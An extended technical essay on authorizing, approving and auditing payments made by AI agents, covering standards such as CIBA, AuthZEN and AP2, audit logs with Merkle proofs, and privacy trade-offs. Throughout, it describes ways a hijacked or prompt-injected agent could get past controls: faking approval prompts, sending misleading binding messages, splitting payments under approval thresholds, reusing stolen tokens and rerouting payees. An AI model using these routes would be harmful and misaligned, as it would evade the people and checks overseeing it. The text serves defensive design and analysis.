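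The server uses the details to ask for consent and returns what the user granted, which may differ from the request. For example, a client can ask to read account information without naming an account, and the user then picks one. The server must also pass the granted details to the service that enforces them, either inside the token or in response to a query about the token.

In an ordinary OAuth login, the request travels through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. Lodderstedt and colleagues require clients to protect the request's details if tampering is a concern. A client can sign the request, or send it directly to the server first and pass only a reference through the browser.

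The RFC doesn't define a standard way to compare two requests, so a server needs rules for each type of request to tell whether a new one asks for less than an approved one. The RFC uses payments as its main example but leaves the definition of each type to whoever designs the API, so two banks could name or interpret the fields differently. It also doesn't make a token single-use.

### Approval on a separate device

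If Alice approved the payment in the window where she chats with the agent, a compromised agent could imitate the approval screen or press the button itself. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a final specification known as CIBA, defines a way to ask for her approval on another device. Its examples include a call centre that authenticates a caller and a shopper who approves a payment by phone.

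The client sends the authorization server a request with a hint about who the user is, such as a username. The server immediately returns an identifier for the request and contacts the user's phone. The client can then check repeatedly for the result, wait for a notification, or have the server deliver the tokens. If Alice refuses, the client receives the error `access_denied`, and if she doesn't answer in time, the request expires.

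The server must reject the identifier if a different client presents it. If the company registers its two agents as separate clients, the invoice agent can't start the approval and have the payment agent collect the token. The payment agent has to start the request itself, as in step 2 above.

CIBA also has an optional `binding_message`, a short text such as "K7-41" that appears on both devices so the user can tell they belong to the same transaction. This helps Alice while she is at her computer, but not during a midnight payment run, when there is no other screen to compare. The client writes the message, so a compromised payment agent could send "Invoice 4471" along with a request to pay someone else. It is safer for the phone to display the `authorization_details`, which RFC 9396 allows in CIBA requests.

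Anyone who can send such requests for Alice's username can flood her phone with prompts. Fernandez and colleagues let servers require a secret code that only the user knows before sending a prompt. The client passes this code to the server, so agent software that handles it once could save and reuse it.

### A denial that invites a request

CIBA is designed for cases where the need for approval is known in advance, but an agent's need may become clear only when a policy blocks it halfway through a task. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard response for that situation. AuthZEN is an OpenID Foundation working group whose existing Authorization API lets a policy enforcement point query a *policy decision point*, the service that evaluates policy, on whether to allow a request. The group adopted the profile in May 2026, according to McGuinness's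 essay *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough*, and Draft 1 is from June.

Announcing the drafts on 15 June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) gave the example of an agent that tries to pay a vendor more than a set threshold. If Alice's own limit were 1,000 euros, the decision point might return:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-3308",
    "reason": "approval_required",
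    "access_request": {
      "template": "manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:50:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

This is still a denial, and the enforcement point must block the payment. The `access_request` object means someone could approve the payment. The enforcement point submits a request that refers to the denial and receives a *task handle*, an identifier for checking progress. The handle survives a restart, so the agent can stop and a new process can resume the task days later. The approval service must check that the approver is eligible, including under any company rule against approving one's own requests.

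When Alice's manager approves, the enforcement point sends the request to the decision point again, with a reference to the approval. The decision point applies the policy in force then, so it can still refuse the request if the company has since suspended the supplier. If the request no longer matches what the manager approved, the suggested reason for refusal is `out_of_scope`, and the agent needs a new approval.

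The way the company sets up the request determines whether a changed amount counts as a mismatch. The profile's comparison always covers the subject, resource and action. It covers other details, called context, only if the decision point has listed them as relevant. If the amount is in the context but not on the list, an agent could get approval for 1,840 euros and pay 8,140. The comparison also leaves out the agent's entry in the subject, because the enforcement point may move it to another field, so the decision point must check separately that the approval belongs to this caller.

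McGuinness argues in *Delegated Authority*, a collection of articles, that CIBA can't replace the profile because a fresh login doesn't settle whether an agent should receive new authority. That seems right for a manager's approval under company policy. For Alice's own approval of one payment, CIBA with detailed authorization data does most of what the profile does, and CIBA is a finished specification.

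The profile also needs additions before it suits payments. Approvals are normally reusable until they expire, which is convenient for reading documents but could let an agent pay the same invoice twice. The base profile doesn't issue tokens either. *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft from September, describes how an authorization server can query a decision point about whether to issue one. The draft fully covers only requests that name a single party. It leaves token exchange, which names both Alice and her agent, to companion documents.

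### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) issues permissions for shopping only after approval. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the approval consists of two signed *mandates*. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

When the buyer is present, the merchant first signs the final checkout, including its contents and price. The shopping agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that shows the buyer the purchase and obtains a signature. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the agent changes the basket after the buyer approves, the merchant computes a different hash and refuses the order.

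The payment companies can check the hash without seeing the shopping list. A company might still try to identify the purchase by requesting the same checkout from the merchant and comparing hashes. AP2 therefore requires a signature method that gives a different result each time, even for identical contents.

Version 0.2 of AP2 added payments made while the buyer is absent. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a buyer who wants two concert tickets close to the stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The agent repeats its understanding of the task, and the buyer confirms it by authenticating, for example with a fingerprint. This creates two *open* mandates, which contain the buyer's conditions and the agent's public key. When tickets go on sale, the agent uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for a specific purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates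 against the buyer's conditions.

Software can easily check the price and the number of tickets, but "close to the stage" needs a more precise definition, such as a list of seating blocks. Otherwise the agent can pass every check and still buy seats the buyer didn't want. A merchant that is unsure can require the buyer to return and confirm.

An open mandate could also authorize too many purchases. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse one unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a payment company can't rely on the agent to obey. The company would need to keep its own record of the open mandates it has accepted.

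AP2 doesn't always require the buyer's own signature, because it lets verifiers accept mandates signed by agent providers on a trusted list. The evidence of consent is then only as reliable as the provider, which is the problem that user-signed delegation was supposed to solve. The current specification doesn't include delegation from one shopping agent to another, so AP2 wouldn't cover the handoff from the invoice agent to the payment agent.

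AP2 is a public specification with sample code. Google announced it in September 2025 and, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, where two working groups are still standardizing it. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes a companion contribution from Mastercard called Verifiable Intent, which gives banks and merchants a common way to check evidence of what a buyer authorized.

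Card companies may not settle on AP2 alone. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on its own draft framework. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer had authorized an agent to do. They don't routinely share that information today.

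### Approval fatigue

All of these designs assume that the approver reads the request. NIST calls the habit of approving without reading "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack on logins, in which someone with a stolen password sends repeated prompts until the victim taps "approve". If Alice approves out of habit, the record still shows her authenticated approval, which weakens the accountability the record was meant to provide.

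NIST gives no measured approval rates. A high rate would be hard to interpret because most requests from a well-behaved agent deserve approval. A better test would be to put wrong account numbers into some requests and count how many the approvers catch.

The number of requests alone can make careful review impossible. If each of the thousand copies of the payment agent sends Alice one request at the end of the month, and she spends 20 seconds on each, reviewing them all will take her more than five and a half hours.

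One remedy is to approve a plan in advance. Alice could review a list of thirty invoices, each with its payee, account and amount, and approve the list once. The server would hash the whole list and issue a separate single-use capability for each line. NIST mentions that model providers are working on similar "flight plans". For tasks whose steps aren't known in advance, McGuinness proposes that a person approve a mission instead. Software drafts the mission's limits from the request, and a trusted authority narrows them before the person sees them.

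Plans reduce the number of prompts more than the amount of reading. Alice could easily miss a wrong account number on line 23 of a plan. With a mission, someone also has to check that the boundaries match what the user wanted, because an enforcement point will apply a boundary even if it is too wide.

The company could instead ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious, for example for payments above 1,000 euros. A misled agent might avoid the prompt by splitting 1,840 euros into two payments of 920. To prevent this, the policy has to add up payments for the same invoice or supplier. Fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue, but Muruaga's tests of a similar rule can't confirm this, because the approver was simulated and never got tired.

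Under McGuinness's profile, approval can come from fixed rules, a risk score or a language model instead of a person. A language model is a weak choice if it reads the same invoice as the agent, since hidden text could mislead both. The profile also permits broad approvals, such as one that lets an agent use a tool for 30 days. These greatly reduce the number of requests but bring back much of the standing permission that approval-gated issuance was supposed to remove. That may be acceptable for searching customer records but is much harder to justify for payments.

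Alice's company would probably do best to divide payments by what has changed. A rule could approve any payment that matches a purchase order and goes to an account the supplier has used before. Alice would see only payments to new payees or changed account numbers, where a misdirected payment is most likely to show up. For the payments she doesn't see, the approval record should name the rule as the approver.

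## From principal to audit evidence

The supplier may complain about invoice 4471 months after Alice approved the payment. By then the capability will have expired, the payment agent's container will no longer exist, and Alice will probably have forgotten the prompt on her phone. An auditor will have to work from what the company and the bank recorded at the time.

### What an auditor has to establish

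An action is *traceable* to a principal if an auditor can start from its effect, such as a line on a bank statement, and follow records back to the person or organisation whose authority the action rested on. The auditor should be able to check each step without relying on the agent's account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, says a company should be able to attach the following to every meaningful action: the agent's identity, the person or system that initiated the action, the authorization in force at the time, and the environment and policies the agent ran under. For a payment, the auditor also needs the exact request and its outcome.

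No single system sees all of this. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual draft at version 01 from September, therefore have each participant record its own part. They propose four types of record:

- *interaction records* of prompts, replies, approvals and refusals;
- *action records* of calls that take effect in another system;
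- *delegation records* of who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits;
- *authorization transition records* of changes in permission, such as an approval, a revocation or an expiry.

All records of one task share a trace identifier, and each also identifies the event that led to it. An auditor can sort the transition records to work out what the payment agent was allowed to do at 10:42:07. The bank's record describes the request the bank received, which may differ from the one the agent reports sending.

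### Alice's payment, field by field

Combined, the records for the payment might give the auditor this:

```
record       rec-90417, trace c41f09d2
principal    alice, accounts department, company.example
login        accounts-login, 09:05:00Z, aal2, session s-4402
workload     spiffe://company.example/accounts/payment-agent, run 93
delegation   alice → invoice-agent/run-58 → payment-agent/run-93
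capability   cap-5521, one use, 10:42:05Z to 10:42:35Z
approval     request hash 9c07..., 10:42:01Z, signed by alice's phone
request      10:42:07Z, pay 1840.00 EUR to DE47...2093,
             invoice 4471, signed by payment-agent/run-93
decision     allow, payment policy version 31
result       paid, bank reference B-77120
```

A different component vouches for almost every line, and an attacker who controls that component can falsify the line:

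| Field | Who vouches for it | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company's staff directory | Attach the name `alice` to someone else |
| Login | The login service | Report a login that Alice never made |
| Workload | The SPIRE server, and Kubernetes for the run number | Give another program the payment agent's identity |
| Delegation | The company's authorization server | Invent a handoff, or leave out the invoice agent |
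| Capability | The company's authorization server | Permit a payment that nobody requested |
| Approval | Alice's phone | Show her one payment and sign another |
| Request | The bank's payment interface, with the agent's signature | Delete the request, but not change it without the agent's key |
| Decision | The bank's policy enforcement point | Allow a forbidden payment and log it as permitted |
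| Result | The bank's ledger | Report a payment that never left the account |

If the authorization server stored the approval without a signature from the phone, an attacker who controlled the server could forge the delegation, the approval and the capability together. The fact that the three fields matched would not be evidence that they were genuine, because they all came from the same server. If the phone has to sign the approval, the attacker must also compromise the phone.

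The request field is reliable only if the agent signed the body of the message. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body, so with DPoP alone the auditor would have to rely on the bank's record of the amount. The company should keep its own copy of what it sent. If the two records differ, the auditor knows that one of them is wrong or that something changed the message in transit.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the components collude.

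### Hash chains, signed heads and a Merkle proof

Even an accurate record is of little use if someone can edit it later. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))
```

If an administrator changes the account number in entry 3, h(3) no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. But an administrator who can rewrite the file can recompute all of them and produce a valid chain. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain. The auditor can detect either change only by comparing the log with an earlier hash that the administrator couldn't alter.

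A *signed log head* provides that earlier hash. At 10:43, the log signs a short statement containing its size, the time and one hash that depends on every entry. It sends copies of this statement to the bank and the auditor. The company can still change an entry before the log signs the head, so the log should sign heads often.

A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes so that the auditor can check one entry without reading the others. Say the log has four entries, which are Alice's login (e1), her approval (e2), the payment (e3) and a ledger correction by Ben (e4). The log hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs:

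```
a = H(e1)    b = H(e2)    c = H(e3)    d = H(e4)
p = H(a, b)               q = H(c, d)
root = H(p, q)
```

The signed head contains the root. To show that the payment is in the log, the company gives the auditor e3 and an *inclusion proof* consisting of d and p. The auditor then:

1. computes c from e3;
2. computes q from c and d;
3. computes H(p, q) and compares it with the root in the signed head.

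If someone has changed the account number in e3, then c, q and the final result all come out differently. The auditor sees only the hash of Ben's correction. The proof grows slowly with the log. For 1,048,576 entries it needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The auditor can also check that a growing log still contains the old entries. If four more entries arrive and their combined hash is r, the new root is H(root, r). An auditor who kept the old root needs only r to confirm that the first four entries haven't changed.

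A dishonest log operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the bank and the other to the auditor, each with a valid head. The bank and the auditor would discover this by comparing heads. Kühlewind and Birkholz use a *transparency log*, which issues signed receipts for records and is designed to prevent conflicting versions. A deployment that needs protection against a compromised transparency log would register its records with several logs and check that they agree.

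None of this reveals an action that was never logged. To find one, the auditor has to compare sources, for example by matching every payment on the bank statement with a capability from the company's authorization server. A payment without a capability would point to a missing record or a way around the controls.

### What Alice's signature proves

Suppose the 1,840 euros went to an attacker's account and Alice denies having approved the payment. The company produces the record, the inclusion proof and the signature from her phone. Treating this evidence as proof that she meant to make the payment, as people often do, combines three separate claims.

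The inclusion proof supports the claim that the record has not been altered since 10:43. The transparency log shows that an entry existed at a certain time, but the entry could already have been false when the log received it. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore also allow for *remote attestation*, which helps to show that a record is authentic by providing evidence of what software was running when the record was produced.

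*The named key signed it.* The signature shows that someone or something with access to the phone's key signed the hash of this request. The signer could have been Alice, a thief with her unlocked phone, or malware. The auditor also needs the enrolment record that connects the key to Alice.

*The named person intended it.* Cryptography can't establish this. The hash covers the account number, but Alice may have checked only the amount. The auditor needs other evidence, such as what the phone displayed, what Alice had asked the invoice agent to do, and which account the supplier register listed at the time. If Alice approved two seconds after the prompt appeared, she probably didn't compare a 22-character account number.

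A signature makes it hard to deny that Alice's key signed the request, which engineers often call non-repudiation, but she can still argue that someone else used the key or that the screen misled her. The log can help settle whether an approval was signed before or after the key was stolen. A thief who takes her phone at noon could use the key to sign an approval dated 10:42, but that approval would be missing from the log as of the 10:43 head. The same head shows that the genuine approval existed before the theft.

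### Signed calls in Authenticated Workflows

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, published in February, propose signing every call between agents, models, tools and data sources. Rajagopalan works at the security company MACAW. When a user logs in through the company's usual login service, their system issues a temporary key pair for the session. Each agent and tool also registers and gets its own keys. A call then works as follows:

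1. The caller signs the arguments, the identifier of the policy that applies, and the session context, which includes a sequence number.
2. The receiver's policy enforcement point verifies the signature and looks up the caller's key in a registry.
3. It checks that nobody has substituted another policy, then evaluates the policy itself. It rejects a sequence number it has already processed.
4. The service carries out the call and signs the result.

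Because the caller signs the request and the service signs the result, neither can easily deny having sent what it signed.

The system also does what Rajagopalan and Rao call *identity bridging*. In their example, a user, also named Alice, logs in with OAuth and uses Claude, which authenticates with an API key and calls tools that authenticate through MCP. Each part identifies callers in its own way, and the tool's log might normally show only the last caller. The system passes on the verified user's identity with each call, so the log reads "Alice via Claude accessed file". An investigator would still want to know which run of the agent made the call.

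Rajagopalan and Rao also offer a proof of non-repudiation. They reason that only the principal has the private key, so a valid signature in an unaltered log proves that the principal acted. But their own threat model includes attackers who obtain private keys, and in that case a signature proves only that someone used the key. The user also doesn't review each call that software signs during the session, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the user intended.

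The log uses a hash chain, and Rajagopalan and Rao assume that the central services, including the log and the key registry, are trustworthy. That may be reasonable inside one company, but an outside auditor who suspects the company would want log heads kept by someone else. The system also writes its log in the background for speed, so the last entries may be missing if the program crashes between an action and the write. Muruaga's authorization envelope avoids this by blocking an action when the audit store isn't available, but this means work stops during an outage.

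In their evaluation, the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and no legitimate operations. The cases covered 11 attack patterns, including prompt injection, stolen tokens and data theft, in different combinations of agent frameworks. They also recreated two known attacks, on OpenAI's Atlas browser and GitHub's MCP server, and the system blocked both. Signing a call took about 102 microseconds, verifying it about 89, and updating the hash chain less than 15.

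These results are stronger evidence about access control than about auditing. None of the 11 patterns was an attempt to alter the audit log, and the tests didn't measure whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from it. The perfect score also depends on the right policies. In the Atlas test, for instance, the policies denied access to paths that contained credentials.

### Linking the decision to the payment

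A log can show that the bank or the company allowed a payment without showing why. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol from the identity company ChainIT that keeps the reasons as separate, linked records. For Alice's payment, these would include:

- a grant that names who gave the agent its authority, for which purposes and up to what amount;
- one evidence record for each fact that the decision relied on, such as the supplier's status, with its source and the time of retrieval;
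- a decision record with the policy version, the required approvals, the reasons and a hash of the exact transaction;
- a record of the single-use credential that permitted the payment, and of whether the agent used it;
- a sealed final record of the whole transaction.

Like the hash stored with Alice's approval, the transaction hash reveals any later change to the payment details. The system also reserves the amount in the budget before issuing the credential, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the last 2,000 euros.

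When the facts change, the system creates a new evidence record and leaves the old one unedited. If the supplier's status changes on 2 December, the auditor can still see what the company knew on 1 December. When the supplier complains, the dispute goes into a supplementary record that refers to the sealed one.

This would help the auditor distinguish a bad decision from a good decision based on bad information. If the supplier register already contained the attacker's account number at 10:42, the evidence record would preserve that number and its source, and the auditor would investigate who changed the register.

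The paper presents an example scenario but no evaluation, so it is unclear how much storage and delay the extra records would add, or whether they would help auditors reach better conclusions. Companies also configure the policy themselves, so complete records can show that the software correctly applied a careless rule.

### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

Most companies are probably far from having such records. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 28% of organisations could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit focused on agent behaviour or access controls.

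Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Strata's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026) page describes the 28% as organisations that can trace actions to a "human sponsor", which is a stricter standard. A company that traces the nightly payment run to a scheduling program, but doesn't know who is responsible for that program, would meet the first description but not the second.

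The figures are also self-reported and date from September and October 2025. Respondents may be wrong about their own systems in either direction. A more convincing test would pick agent actions at random, ask each company to identify the principal within a day, and check the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), published in March, reports that in another survey 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. The two results are at least consistent, since a company has to know that an agent acted before it can trace the action.

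### The IETF's AUDIT session

Companies also record different things in different formats, which makes it hard to follow a task from one organisation to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the person ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the person can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

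*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made in May, for an IETF session on forming a working group. The group would define common audit records and a way for services to pass each other the identifiers that link those records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but it held an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. This was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group.

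The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes and excluded presentations of proposed solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing, and its privacy and scope. Three speakers were to present use cases: Jonathan Rosenberg on end users, Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud services, and Nick Steele on auditing audio and text. The longest item was a 30-minute open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible group.

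### What linked records reveal about users

Heather Flanagan left the November meeting concerned about privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that linked records of agent activity can reveal more than web tracking does. A website visit shows that someone looked at flights, while an agent's instructions might show that the person has a medical condition, has a limited budget, and wants to get to a job interview without their employer finding out. Even if no single company knows all of this, shared identifiers could let several companies piece it together.

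The objection applies to the audit designs above. Kühlewind and Birkholz themselves warn that a trace identifier shows outsiders that a larger task exists, and that the delegation chain identifies everyone who took part earlier. The links between events also reveal how the task was organised. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, so a service that needs only to check authority shouldn't automatically receive the person's identity.

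One remedy is to give each service a different identifier for the same person. Suppose Alice uses a personal agent to book the flight and a medical appointment. The agent's provider could compute the identifiers with a secret key k:

```
id for the airline = HMAC(k, "alice", "airline")
id for the clinic  = HMAC(k, "alice", "clinic")
```

Each company sees the same identifier whenever Alice returns, but the airline and the clinic can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The provider can recompute both identifiers if an investigator has a legal right to know who she is. Anyone who steals k can also compute the identifiers of any user whose name they can guess.

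The provider would have to vary the agent's keys too. If the agent proves possession of the same key at the airline and the clinic, its public key works as a shared identifier. So does an email address or a payment card that Alice uses at both.

Another remedy is *selective disclosure*, which lets the holder of a signed record reveal some fields and hide others. For each field, the issuer generates a random value called a salt, and computes

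```
commitment = H(salt, field name, value)
```

The issuer signs the list of commitments. To reveal the amount of Alice's payment, the company gives the auditor that field and its salt, and the auditor recomputes the commitment. The other fields stay hidden. If the commitments were unsalted, an auditor could discover a hidden amount by hashing every plausible number until one matched.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest similar measures for audit records. A transparency log could receive only a hash of a conversation while the company keeps the text. Services could encrypt the trace identifiers they pass on so that only certain auditors can read them. At the boundary between two organisations, the sender could replace the delegation chain with an opaque identifier and keep the information needed to recover the chain. Some information still leaks, because even a registered hash reveals that something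 happened at a particular time.

These protections make investigations slower and sometimes impossible. If an attacker takes over a personal agent and uses it at thirty shops, each shop sees a different identifier and one odd purchase, so only the agent's provider can connect the cases. If the provider is abroad, uncooperative or itself under suspicion, the investigator may be unable to continue.

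Selective disclosure also lets the company, as holder, control what an auditor sees. The company can't falsify a hidden field, but it can refuse to reveal an embarrassing one. The auditor therefore needs a contract or legal power that requires disclosure, and has to know which fields to ask for.

For Alice's work payment, the balance favours traceability. The bank has to know its customer and which employee gave the order, but it doesn't need her conversation with the invoice agent. The company could log only a salted hash of the conversation, but it would then have to keep the text and the salt for as long as a dispute is likely. If it deletes the text after 90 days and the supplier complains after six months, the auditor can confirm that the log has a hash for a conversation but can't find out whether Alice mentioned an account number.

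## What verified authority does not settle

Suppose that every mechanism in Alice's chain works as designed. The case for calling her payment legitimate, meaning that she intended to permit it, then has four premises:

1. The bank has verified the acting subject, which is the payment agent acting for Alice.
2. The delegation is valid. Alice passed on her authority, no agent widened it, and nobody has withdrawn it.
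3. The capability is narrow, so it permits only what the task needs.
4. Whatever a verified subject does under a valid delegation and within a narrow capability is something the principal intended to permit.

Premises 1 to 3 are mostly matters for software, and engineers can test them. Premise 4 is about what Alice wanted.

### A test that assumes a hijacked model

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 31 August 2026) proposes a demanding standard for the technical part. This *untrusted-model* standard assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, can't use a stolen credential outside the workload it belongs to, and leaves a record that shows who was responsible. Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't count towards passing.

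They consider four threats:

- *Confused deputy:* injected text leads an agent to misuse authority that it legitimately holds, as in Hardy's compiler story.
- *Token theft:* an attacker copies a bearer token and uses it elsewhere.
- *Privilege escalation:* injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- *Compromised sub-agent:* an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

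From these they derive eight requirements:

1. Cryptography traces the authority at every handoff back to a human grant.
2. A handoff can narrow authority but never widen it.
3. Each credential works only for one workload identity.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically.
6. Revocations reach the policy enforcement points promptly.
7. A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to a delegation chain.
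8. Infrastructure outside the model makes every authorization decision.

The last requirement matters most, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it to the attacker.

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a program to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes the same token to every sub-agent, and lets the model decide what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, as they were bound to with that design. The researchers then assessed the default settings of four widely used products, by different methods:

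| Product | Method | Threats that the defaults fail to prevent | Requirements that the defaults meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model | All four | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | All four | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | All four | None |
| MCP, July 2026 version | Read the authorization specification | Three, and token theft in part | Short expiry in full, five others in part |

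LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen aren't presented as authorization systems, so the result means developers have to add one. The MCP row is less certain because one of the paper's tables lists partial support for key rotation and revocation, while another lists both as out of scope.

The researchers also compared nine standards and token formats with the eight requirements and found that none meets them all. SPIFFE supplies workload identity and key rotation, for example, while macaroons and Biscuit allow tokens to be narrowed. To combine such features, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a *broker*, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. At each handoff, it issues a new token that is narrower than the last, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent's workload identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model.

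The broker stopped all four threats. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token or delegating a token that the caller doesn't hold. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach a mean of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held a shared bearer token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

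These figures mainly confirm that the code follows its design. A random guess at an HMAC practically never succeeds, so the forgery test mostly shows that the signature check works. The mean of 1.5 only reflects the size of the tasks that the researchers delegated. If a sub-agent's task were to pay any of 300 suppliers, it could reach 300 payments and the broker would allow them all.

Because the tests used scripts instead of real agents, they also can't show how often tight permissions would stop a real agent from finishing legitimate work, or how often developers would then loosen them. The synthetic environment describes every action only by its tool and resource, but a payment also has an amount, a payee and a reason. A real deployment would have to translate each call into the broker's terms, and a mistake there could make a forbidden call look permitted. The evaluation of the 160-line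 program doesn't cover outages or several brokers that must share revocations.

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that they haven't connected the broker to the four products or tested it with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. Their results are still reasonable evidence that software outside the model can enforce the technical conditions with little delay.

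### Premise 1: the bank has verified the subject

One attack on the broker succeeded, in which the attacker presented a stolen token along with the victim's workload identity. The broker checks that the identity named in the token matches the one the caller proves, and they match if the attacker has the victim's key or can run code that passes workload attestation as the victim. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as an assumption of the design, not a flaw. That is fair, since tying a token to an identity can't make the token safer than the identity. But a company with loose attestation selectors therefore has weak protection against stolen tokens too.

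Prompt injection doesn't require a stolen identity, because the genuine payment agent signs the attacker's request. Premise 1 is then true, but the bank can't tell from it whose instructions the model followed.

### Premise 2: the delegation is valid

A delegation can be valid when Alice makes it but no longer justified when the agent uses it. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that services should therefore evaluate authority when the agent acts. Their document is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which has not ratified it.

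They compare the problem to a familiar type of software bug called *time-of-check to time-of-use*, in which a program checks a fact and then relies on it after the fact has changed. One form of the problem is *ghost execution*, in which an agent's credentials outlast their purpose, as when the payment agent kept retrying a payment that Alice had withdrawn.

Bucci and colleagues sort failures of delegated authority into five categories: failure to bound, attest, enforce, authenticate or interpret it properly. In a real example they give, a person and an autonomous agent co-wrote an Internet-Draft and submitted it through an open GitHub route without the working group's authorization. The access records showed a valid contributor, but no check compared the submission with what the group wanted.

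The proposed check uses the current state of the authority, the delegation chain, the purpose, and the *subject agency state*, which describes whether the person behind the delegation can still direct or stop the agent. This state can be normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. If the person became unresponsive, a representative chosen in advance would take over. If the service can't establish that authority still exists, it should refuse by default, with deliberate exceptions for cases such as emergencies.

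The proposal addresses a gap for someone whose personal agent pays the household bills while they are in a coma. It would be hard to carry out, because software would have to infer a person's state from signs such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour. That requires continuous monitoring and could lock out someone who is only tired. The draft mentions working implementations but gives no error rates, and it does not say who has the authority to decide that a person is impaired. Alice's employer needs this less, because the authority belongs to the company and a colleague can take over her work.

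Checking at the moment of action also works only if the bank has trustworthy information then. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money is at risk when the bank lacks it. Suppose a company approves payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. For each one it approves the original payee and an alternative, and it allows at most one switch. It later decides to switch the first payment, but the payments fall due before the bank can verify that decision.

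A hijacked agent can now send the first payment to its original payee and switch the payee of the second instead. Every transfer has a valid signature, an approved payee and the right amount, but 16 units (12 + 4) go to the wrong parties. The bank can't block these four transfers without also blocking legitimate ones, because the same transfers would be correct if the company had decided to switch the second payment.

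The worst-case loss still depends on the type of limit. If the bank allows only one switch, the worst loss is 16 units. If it caps the total value of switched payments, the cap must be at least 12 so that the company can switch the largest payment. The agent can then switch all three small payments and send the 12-unit payment to the original payee, for a loss of 24. Zheng and colleagues prove that limiting the number of switches gives the lowest possible worst-case loss under their assumptions. Delaying payment until trusted evidence of the decision arrives would remove the risk for any payment that can wait.

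### Premise 3: the capability is narrow

A narrow capability limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to get the same result. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured what agents could actually bring about in 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they identified the smallest groups of participants (the user, an agent or a reviewing model) that could achieve it.

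In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, 597 of the outcomes were possible. The main agent could achieve 318 alone, and the other 279 also required the user. The average number of participants required was therefore

```
(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.47
```

Switching to Full Access mode added only two outcomes, for a total of 599, but it raised the share that the agent could achieve alone from 53% to 100%.

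OpenCode's Plan mode prevents the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool but still lets it run shell commands. Plan mode and the standard Build mode allowed the same 537 outcomes with one participant each. In Gemini CLI, Plan mode removes shell access, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

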